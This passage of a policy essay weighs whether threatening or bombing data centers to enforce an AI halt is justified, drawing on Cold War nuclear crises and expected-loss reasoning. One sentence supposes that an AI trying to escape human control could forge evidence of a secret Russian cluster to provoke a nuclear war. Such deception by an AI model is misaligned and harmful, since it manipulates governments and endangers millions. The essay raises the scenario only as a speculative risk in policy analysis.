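American planners badly underestimated the Soviet force that an invasion of Cuba would have faced in 1962. They thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were more than 40,000. They had not confirmed that any nuclear warheads were there, but the Soviets had about 100 for short-range weapons alone, including cruise missiles for use against the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Moscow had ordered its commander not to use them without permission, but they had no mechanical locks to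 stop him. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned about these weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992.

The planners had detailed photographs of the missile sites from daily flights over Cuba, but they were wrong about how the Soviet forces there had prepared to respond. A coalition about to bomb a data center could make the same mistake with equally good pictures of the building.

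The blockade was dangerous too. On 27 October the crews of American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Some Soviet sailors have said that the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer talked him out of it, but others dispute this.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a blockade is cutting off the supply of chips, which also leaves time to negotiate. Kennedy kept bargaining even as more of the missiles in Cuba became ready to fire, because the Soviet Union could still take finished missiles home. People who expect a superintelligence to escape human control believe there would be nothing left to bargain over once a project succeeded. The Cuban case therefore supports pressure short of bombing while a project is at an early stage, but it is less useful to a government that believes the project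 is about to succeed.

### China's first bomb

The political scientist Jack Levy says the clearest example of a limited shift in power that can provoke a preventive attack is a country acquiring nuclear weapons. China came close to acquiring them soon after the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Kennedy expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on.

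McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that officials had talked about preventive action against China's nuclear programme but had not seriously planned it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified files to show that officials had done a good deal of planning, with Bundy at the centre. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage, a blockade, air attacks and one tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called open military force unrealistic because China might sign the ban and then break it. The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet help might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

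In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He thought the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed raids by Taiwanese commandos. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. Baotou made uranium compounds and fuel components, but American analysts believed it had a reactor making plutonium for China's first bomb. China was relying on enriched uranium from another plant, at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was well behind schedule. Lanzhou produced its first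 satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964.

The Americans were also wrong about when China would first test a nuclear bomb. In February 1961 US Air Force planners wrote that China might test one late that year, according to a document in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). In August 1964 the intelligence agencies expected no test before the end of the year. On 15 October 1964 CIA scientists forecast a test within six to eight months, and China tested its bomb the next day.

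Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, examined something the White House had largely taken for granted, which was how China would behave once it had the bomb. In October 1963 he concluded that Chinese leaders would remain cautious, because American forces could hit China and China could not hit back at the United States. In April 1964 he studied an attack and found four main problems:

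- The United States might not have found all the important sites.
- Destroying them might gain only four or five years, after which China would probably have underground plants and better air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- Other countries would condemn an unprovoked attack.

Johnson thought foreign governments might accept force against a China that was openly flouting worldwide arms control treaties. But China would probably have its bomb before anyone could negotiate those treaties. Advocates of an AI halt have the same timing problem, because they need the treaty to be in place before the dangerous project begins.

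After the Chinese test, George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, argued that Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three of its biggest cities would damage the United States far more than the same loss would damage China.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China's nuclear test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack. They were still willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that he took the Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace.

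China did not become the reckless nuclear power that Kennedy feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. The fear that other Asian countries would want the bomb was better founded. India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962, exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed in 1998.

### Moscow's threat to China in 1969

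Five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union, rather than the United States, was raising the possibility of a strike on China's nuclear sites. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and Soviet forces attacked the Chinese positions there two weeks later. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few missiles. In August, according to a passage quoted by National Review, a KGB officer, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Davydov argued that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao Zedong.

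The Soviet Union didn't attack, and nobody without access to its archives can say how close it came. According to History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian*, Liu Chenshan claims that Moscow backed down after Washington warned that a strike would start a third world war. American statements on record were much milder. In September 1969, a State Department official said in a speech that escalation would deeply concern the United States. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow's threat was serious.

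Chinese leaders believed the Soviet threat of attack in 1969 was real. They put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time they have ever done so, and had left Beijing by October, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Border talks opened that month.

The Soviet threat seems to have helped bring China back to negotiations. But China continued its nuclear programme and carried out two more nuclear tests in late September, during the crisis. The confrontation also gave Beijing a reason to improve relations with the United States, and President Nixon visited in 1972. A credible enough threat can get a nuclear power to talk, but talking was a much smaller concession for China than giving up its bomb would have been.

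Both superpowers had reasons to fear a Chinese bomb, but they never wanted to attack at the same time. The United States raised the idea with the Soviet Union in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviets refused. By the time the Soviets raised it in 1969, the United States had begun to see China as a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union. A coalition led by the United States and China could split in the same way over a third country, such as Russia, that one of them valued as a partner.

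### How much survival proves

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war after any of these decisions, but that is only weak evidence that restraint was safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years ($0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$). At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 92%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

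The preventive attack von Neumann wanted would certainly have started a war, and nobody knows how it would have ended. If the Cuban crisis had later led to nuclear war, survivors might have remembered him for predicting it, but that wouldn't have made him right to want the attack. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians accept uncertainty and distrust general lessons, which disappoints policymakers who want to use the past. These cases are better evidence of how leaders reason under threat than of how likely a strike is to end in nuclear war.

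### An ultimatum to a government that doubts the danger

Soon after the TIME essay appeared, a critic asked readers to imagine the United States as the target. In his example, Xi Jinping announces that AI threatens everyone's survival. He gives Washington six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. The critic expects this to happen:

1. American leaders doubt the danger and suspect a bluff.
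2. They reason that if they give in, China will make further demands, and other countries will copy it. The critic puts the chance that they comply at under 1%.
3. They speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear weapons, and take less care over safety.
4. They move data centers to places that are harder to bomb, and warn China that they will retaliate.
5. When the deadline passes, China either backs down, which makes its next threat less believable, or attacks and risks nuclear war.

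The threat would therefore have raised the risk of nuclear war and might have raised the risk from AI as well. A treaty wouldn't change this if a nuclear power refused to sign it.

The critic's figure of 1% is a guess, but a simple comparison shows why a threat can backfire. Let $V$ be what a government expects to gain from its AI project, and $H$ the harm it expects the project to do. Without any threat, it stops when $H > V$. A threat adds $S$, the harm it expects from an attack, which depends on how likely it thinks the attack is. But the threat also adds $R$, the cost of being seen to give in. The government now stops when

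$$H + S > V + R.$$

The threat makes stopping more attractive only if $S$ is larger than $R$. Suppose $V$ is 100 and $H$ is 110, so the government would stop if left alone. If giving in to the threat would add 30 to its loss from stopping, and an attack it thinks unlikely adds only 10 to its expected loss from carrying on, it would lose 130 by stopping and 120 by carrying on, so it carries on.

A nuclear arsenal makes this worse for the attackers, because the target can expect them to hesitate and will estimate a lower $S$. Announcing the rule early and applying it to everyone, as Yudkowsky advises, should raise $S$ and might also lower $R$, since obeying a general rule is less humiliating than obeying a rival. In 1969 China took the Soviet threat seriously, but the Soviets asked it only to negotiate. China would have found an order to close its nuclear programme far harder to accept.

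The critic also worried that an AI already trying to escape human control might want a nuclear war, if it expected to survive one. It could plant false evidence of a secret cluster in Russia and wait for other governments to threaten an attack. This is speculative, but forged documents did help the case for invading Iraq.

### A treaty with few strong outsiders

Defenders of the treaty answer that the ultimatum they have in mind would come from most of the world, after the United States and China had closed their own large projects. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow those two. The remaining nuclear powers are Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None of them makes the most advanced AI chips at scale, so controls on the chip supply would hold most of them back.

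This is a good answer to much of the objection, because it would make a confrontation with a nuclear power rare. Russia is the most serious exception, because it has more than 5,000 warheads and might buy or smuggle chips before the treaty took effect.

But the answer works only if the hardest negotiation, the one between the United States and China, has already succeeded. Until then, each is the strongest possible holdout, and a strike on either is the case the critic described. The answer also fails if one of them signs and later breaks out. The other, backed by much weaker allies, would then have to threaten a nuclear superpower, and would probably have less time than Kennedy had in 1962.

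### When the target shares the fear

Defenders also reply that AI differs from an ordinary quarrel between states, because the people of a country that built an uncontrolled superintelligence would die with everyone else. Yudkowsky wanted governments to present the halt as a common interest, never as a contest between nations. A government that agreed would have its own reason to stop, and could describe stopping as its own choice.

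Enemies have sometimes recognized a common danger. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* says the Cuban crisis sobered Khrushchev's government, which told the Chinese Communists in 1963 that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle". That summer the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in the limited test ban. But these governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, and had just come close to using them on each other. Even so, France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, and the members did not bomb either country to stop them.

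The common danger helps the coalition least when the target's leaders don't believe in it. Leaders who are convinced that the project would kill them will stop without a threat, but if they think the danger is invented, the coalition has to rely entirely on the threat of attack. The coalition can't convince them that the danger is real by showing that it is worried enough to start a war.

A threat could help most with a government that fears AI but also fears that others will cheat. Its leaders would stop if they were sure everyone else had, and a credible promise to act against cheats might reassure them. But inspections and control of the chip supply could provide much the same reassurance with less risk of nuclear war. The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would be willing to spend enormous sums on safety research, and to cut a holdout off from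 chips and the internet before anyone considered bombing it.

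## Whether the stakes justify acting on an uncertain estimate

The last premise of the argument for force is that the stakes outweigh any remaining doubt. Defenders can admit that intelligence services make mistakes. Their strongest reply to the record of false alarms is that attacking a harmless target is a less serious mistake than sparing a dangerous one. A government that bombs a harmless data center can apologise, pay compensation and let the owner rebuild. If it spares one that produces an uncontrolled superintelligence, extinction will leave nobody to correct the error or hold an inquiry, as Britain did after Iraq.

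The reply is right about extinction but wrong to assume that a mistaken strike would be small and repairable, because a strike could lead to nuclear war. Comparing the two mistakes requires some estimate of how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be.

### The expected-loss rule

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A government that wanted to minimise expected losses would strike if

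$$p \times e \times X > q \times N + C$$

where

- $p$ is the chance of extinction without the strike
- $e$ is the share of that risk that the strike removes
- $X$ is the loss if humanity dies out
- $q$ is the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war
- $N$ is the loss in such a war
- $C$ is everything else the strike costs, such as deaths at the site

Suppose, for illustration, that a strike removes a fifth of the extinction risk ($e = 0.2$) and has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war ($q = 0.05$) that would be 60% as bad as extinction ($N = 0.6X$). Ignoring $C$, the expected loss from war is $0.05 \times 0.6X = 0.03X$. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects the strike to prevent a loss of $0.1 \times 0.2X = 0.02X$, and should not strike. If they put it at 95%, the strike prevents an expected loss of $0.19X$, and they should strike.

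The answer changes at $p = 0.03 / 0.2$, or 15%. Most of the median survey answers are below that, and Yudkowsky's estimate is far above it. The threshold depends heavily on the other guesses. If the strike removed only 5% of the risk, which is possible given how Iraq's programme grew after Osirak, the threshold would rise to 60%. If the chance of nuclear war were 1%, the threshold would fall to 3%, but no past case is similar enough to show whether the chance is 1% or 5%.

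The rule overstates the loss from a nuclear war because it counts everyone killed, even if AI would have killed the same people a little later. At $p = 0.95$, a 76% chance of extinction remains after the strike, so the people killed in the war would otherwise have had only a 24% chance of surviving. Correcting for this cuts the expected loss from war to about $0.007X$. At $p = 0.1$ the correction hardly matters, and the strike still looks wrong. The rule also favors the attacker in one way, because it treats killing people as no worse than failing to save them. McMahan, for one, would require a much larger margin when the people killed were not liable to attack.

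### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The figure of $0.6X$ comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), which *Extinction of the human species* cites. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, about 60% of those now alive. In their largest scenario, 4,400 warheads hit targets in seven countries, and the explosions kill 360 million people. Burning cities then send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The air over farmland cools by up to 15°C, and three or four years after the war crops yield about 90% fewer calories. Most of the victims die of hunger, many of them in countries that took no part in the war.

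A war with a smaller nuclear power could still cause widespread famine. For a war between India and Pakistan, the same calculation gives between 255 million and 2.5 billion people without food after two years, depending on the number and power of the weapons used.

These totals assume that countries stop trading food and have eaten their reserves within a year. They leave out unusual sources of food such as seaweed. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* argues that the longer-term effects will depend crucially on how the food system adapts. Researchers also disagree about the soot. Reisner and colleagues predict that less of it would form and spread, with milder consequences.

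The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) at the request of Congress did not settle the matter. It reviewed existing research without running its own models, and found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the effects on harvests. It thought countries were more likely to use around half of their arsenals than all of them, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split between institutions. Most scientists at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while most at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons doubt it. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

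The 2022 figures have no accepted replacement yet. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses a range of 260 million to 5.3 billion people short of food. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement for a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives a range of deaths from none to everyone on Earth.

With $e$ and $q$ as before, the choice of estimate changes how sure a government would need to be about AI:

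| Deaths in the nuclear war | $N$ as a share of $X$ | Strike if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million, from the explosions alone | 0.04 | About 1% |
| 5 billion of 8 billion | 0.6 | 15% |
| Everyone | 1 | 25% |

A disagreement about smoke can therefore reverse the decision for anyone whose $p$ is between 1% and 25%, which includes many AI researchers.

### Counting future generations

The table counts only people now alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors could rebuild, and human history might continue for a very long time. On this view, the loss from extinction also includes all the lives that would have followed.

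Suppose this makes a nuclear war with survivors only a thousandth as bad as extinction, so that $N = 0.001X$. The expected loss from war falls to $0.05 \times 0.001X = 0.00005X$. Even at $p = 0.001$, the strike prevents an expected loss of $0.0002X$, four times as much. A government should then strike whenever $p$ is above one in 4,000.

At that threshold, no plausible finding about the danger could change the decision. A strike is justified at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% as well as at Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and it would still go ahead if inspectors examined the project and lowered the estimate from 95% to 0.1%. The kind of work that might have prevented the mistake over Iraq, such as questioning Curveball's story or listening to the Energy Department's engineers, would make no difference.

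But the calculation assumes that humanity recovers fully from a nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* judges that such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, which is some way short of a guarantee that civilization would come back. Let $r$ be the chance that a nuclear war permanently ends humanity's prospects. If future generations outweigh everything else, $N$ is roughly $r \times X$, and a government should strike only if

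$$p \times e > q \times r.$$

With $r$ at 1%, the right side is $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. The left side, at $p = 0.001$, is only $0.0002$, so the comparison no longer favours a strike. Counting future generations raises the stakes on both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't settle the matter in favour of bombing. A government would still have to compare two small probabilities that nobody can measure.

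Because $X$ is so large, the conclusion also depends heavily on $e$. If a raid drives a project underground and leads its sponsor to spend more on it and less on safety, the raid might increase the risk of extinction. Then $e$ would be negative, and the more someone cares about future generations, the worse the raid would look.

### The one percent doctrine

The Bush administration faced a version of this argument two months after the September 11, 2001 attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind quotes Cheney as saying that if there was a one percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

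Suskind thinks the one percent doctrine separated analysis from action. In an interview, Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he linked it to the war in Iraq and said it let the United States operate in an "evidence-free realm". But the administration obviously did not react to every one-percent threat as though it were certain, as Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes, and no government has enough soldiers to do so.

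Cheney's principle is cruder than the expected-loss rule. With the original figures, if the chance of extinction is 1%, a strike prevents an expected loss of $0.002X$, far less than the $0.03X$ expected loss from nuclear war. Treating the 1% as a certainty multiplies the benefit by a hundred, to $0.2X$, which favors the strike. But the strike also has at least a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. If a government treats that as certain too, the expected loss from war becomes $0.6X$, and it should hold back. A government can therefore use the doctrine to justify either decision by choosing which danger to treat as certain.

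People who use the expected-loss rule will act as Cheney recommended if they make $X$ large enough and assume that humanity would recover from a nuclear war, even though they don't round anything up.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Yudkowsky himself named this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can name as large a number as he likes. If the number grows faster than the victim's estimate of the threat's probability shrinks, the expected harm from refusing will eventually outweigh the loss of five dollars. Almost everyone thinks paying would be absurd, but philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

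One proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the cut-off at one in 10,000, which he reckoned was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day. This cut-off would exclude the mugger's argument but not the argument for striking at $p = 0.001$, which is ten times Buffon's limit. People insure their houses against smaller risks than that. Calling the defenders' case a Pascal's mugging therefore dismisses it too quickly.

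Any cut-off also has awkward results, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Suppose someone can save a million lives for certain or accept a 99% chance of saving a billion. The gamble seems better. It also seems better to give up 1% of that chance to save a thousand times as many lives, and to keep making the same trade. After a thousand steps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000. Anyone who would rather save the million for certain than take that final gamble must either refuse one of the steps, despite its slight loss in probability and enormous gain in lives, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

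Governments can't wait for philosophers to solve this, but they also face a more practical difficulty. If we count future generations and assume recovery, the decision depends on whether $p$ is above or below 0.025%. A forecaster would have to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 10,000 for an event that has never happened. The chance that the forecaster's method is wrong is surely greater than either risk. Estimates this small mostly reflect how willing the forecaster is to defer to people who are more worried.

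### When several governments can strike

The expected-loss rule describes one government making one decision, but Article XII leaves the decision to each member of the treaty. Suppose ten states are able to strike a project that is in fact harmless, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do it. The chance that all ten hold back is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 40%.

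Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that even if everyone involved cares only about the common good, the one who acts is whoever most overestimates the benefit of acting. In their model, several agents judge a harmful act, each with some random error. If the harm equals the typical size of the errors, a single agent would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts rises to about half. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the act.

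In one of their examples, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped to start Britain's bomb project. He later believed he had overestimated the German threat.

The 40% figure is probably too high for AI. Few states could bomb a well-defended data center in another country, and if only three could, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall to 14%. Governments also tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten governments trusted the same defector or the same theory of AI, the chance could be close to 5%. But the halt is supposed to last for decades, and every suspicious building would give each government another chance to make a mistake.

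Defenders can also apply this argument to AI companies. Any one of several companies could build a superintelligence despite everyone else's objections, and the most optimistic company is the most likely to do it. This seems right, and it is one of the better arguments for a halt, but it doesn't follow that enforcement should depend on whichever government is most alarmed.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence before acting, require a stronger case than they would if they were alone, or hold a vote. If the United States and China each had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to strike, requiring both to agree would cut the chance of a mistaken strike to $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%, as long as their errors were independent. But this requirement would also increase the risk of doing nothing about a real danger. If each government had a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous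 project, both would recognise it only 36% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this problem as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

A joint decision rule is a good answer to the problem of many deciders, but the defenders would have to write one into Article XII. Even then, it would not protect against an error that all the deciders share.

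A more general objection to deferring to the group is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the concession. But Ellsberg published documents, and people who thought he was wrong could argue with him afterwards. An airstrike on a country with nuclear weapons might not leave that opportunity, so it is a poor case for encouraging the same independence of mind.

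### High estimates and the risk of doing nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the problems with tiny probabilities don't apply to their argument, because they think $p$ is high. This reply succeeds, because someone who believes there is a 95% chance of extinction, and accepts the other illustrative figures, should favour the strike even without counting future people. But the conclusion then depends on whether the high estimate is right, so evidence about $p$ matters again.

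A modest change in how far a government trusts that estimate could decide whether it attacks. Suppose its leaders think there is one chance in ten that Yudkowsky's 95% is the right figure, and nine in ten that the right figure is 1%. Their own estimate should be $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.01$, or about 10%, which is below the original threshold of 15%. If they gave his figure two chances in ten, their estimate would be about 20%, and they should strike.

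Defenders can't reasonably argue that $p$ is high and then, when someone challenges the estimate, reply that even a small chance would be enough. The second claim is a separate argument with much weaker support. It depends on counting future generations, on humanity being almost certain to recover from nuclear war, and on having a way to tell tiny risks apart.

Defenders also say that refusing to act is a bet. Doing nothing does carry a risk, as it did for France in the Rhineland in 1936. But much of this argument's apparent strength comes from comparing a strike only with doing nothing, and governments have other choices. Suppose that cutting off the supply of chips would remove 15% of the risk with little danger of war, while an airstrike would remove 20%. The strike's advantage is then only 5 percentage points, so $e$ should be 0.05, and $p$ would have to exceed 60% before the strike was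 the better choice.

### Waiting for better evidence

Extinction is irreversible, which is usually an argument for acting quickly. But a strike is irreversible too, and a government that waits can usually still strike later, so irreversibility can also be an argument for delay. The value of waiting depends on what the government would learn.

Take the original figures again, with $p$ at 20%. A strike now prevents an expected loss of $0.04X$ and costs $0.03X$, a net gain of $0.01X$. Now suppose that six months of inspections and testing would produce one of two results. There is a one-in-four chance that $p$ rises to 65%, and a three-in-four chance that it falls to 5%. (The average is still 20%, as it should be.)

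- If $p$ rises to 65%, a strike gains $0.13X - 0.03X = 0.10X$.
- If it falls to 5%, a strike would lose more than it saved, so the government doesn't attack and gains nothing.

Waiting is therefore worth $0.25 \times 0.10X = 0.025X$, two and a half times as much as striking at once. It also spares the harmless project in most cases.

The government would do better to strike now than to wait for the results if there were more than a 60% chance that the project would finish or move out of reach before they came in. The target could also use the time to scatter its chips. If that halved $e$ to 0.1, waiting would be worth slightly less than $0.01X$, and striking immediately would again be marginally better. Past raids on nuclear programmes give some support to this concern about delay, since the more successful ones came early.

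Six months of waiting might not produce such evidence. Inspectors could count the chips in that time, but when the run ends, scientists might still disagree about what the finished system would do. Many of those who fear superintelligence expect no clear warning, so their estimate will hardly change before the deadline and they gain little by waiting. Waiting is also pointless for someone who would strike whenever $p$ exceeds one in 4,000, because an inspection is unlikely to lower the estimate that far.

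Waiting is much easier to justify when the people doing the dangerous work wait as well. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the hazards together. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming. They lost several months of research. A government watching a foreign training run gets no such pause unless it can persuade the other side to stop. Until then, the run gets a month closer to completion with each month the government spends on study.
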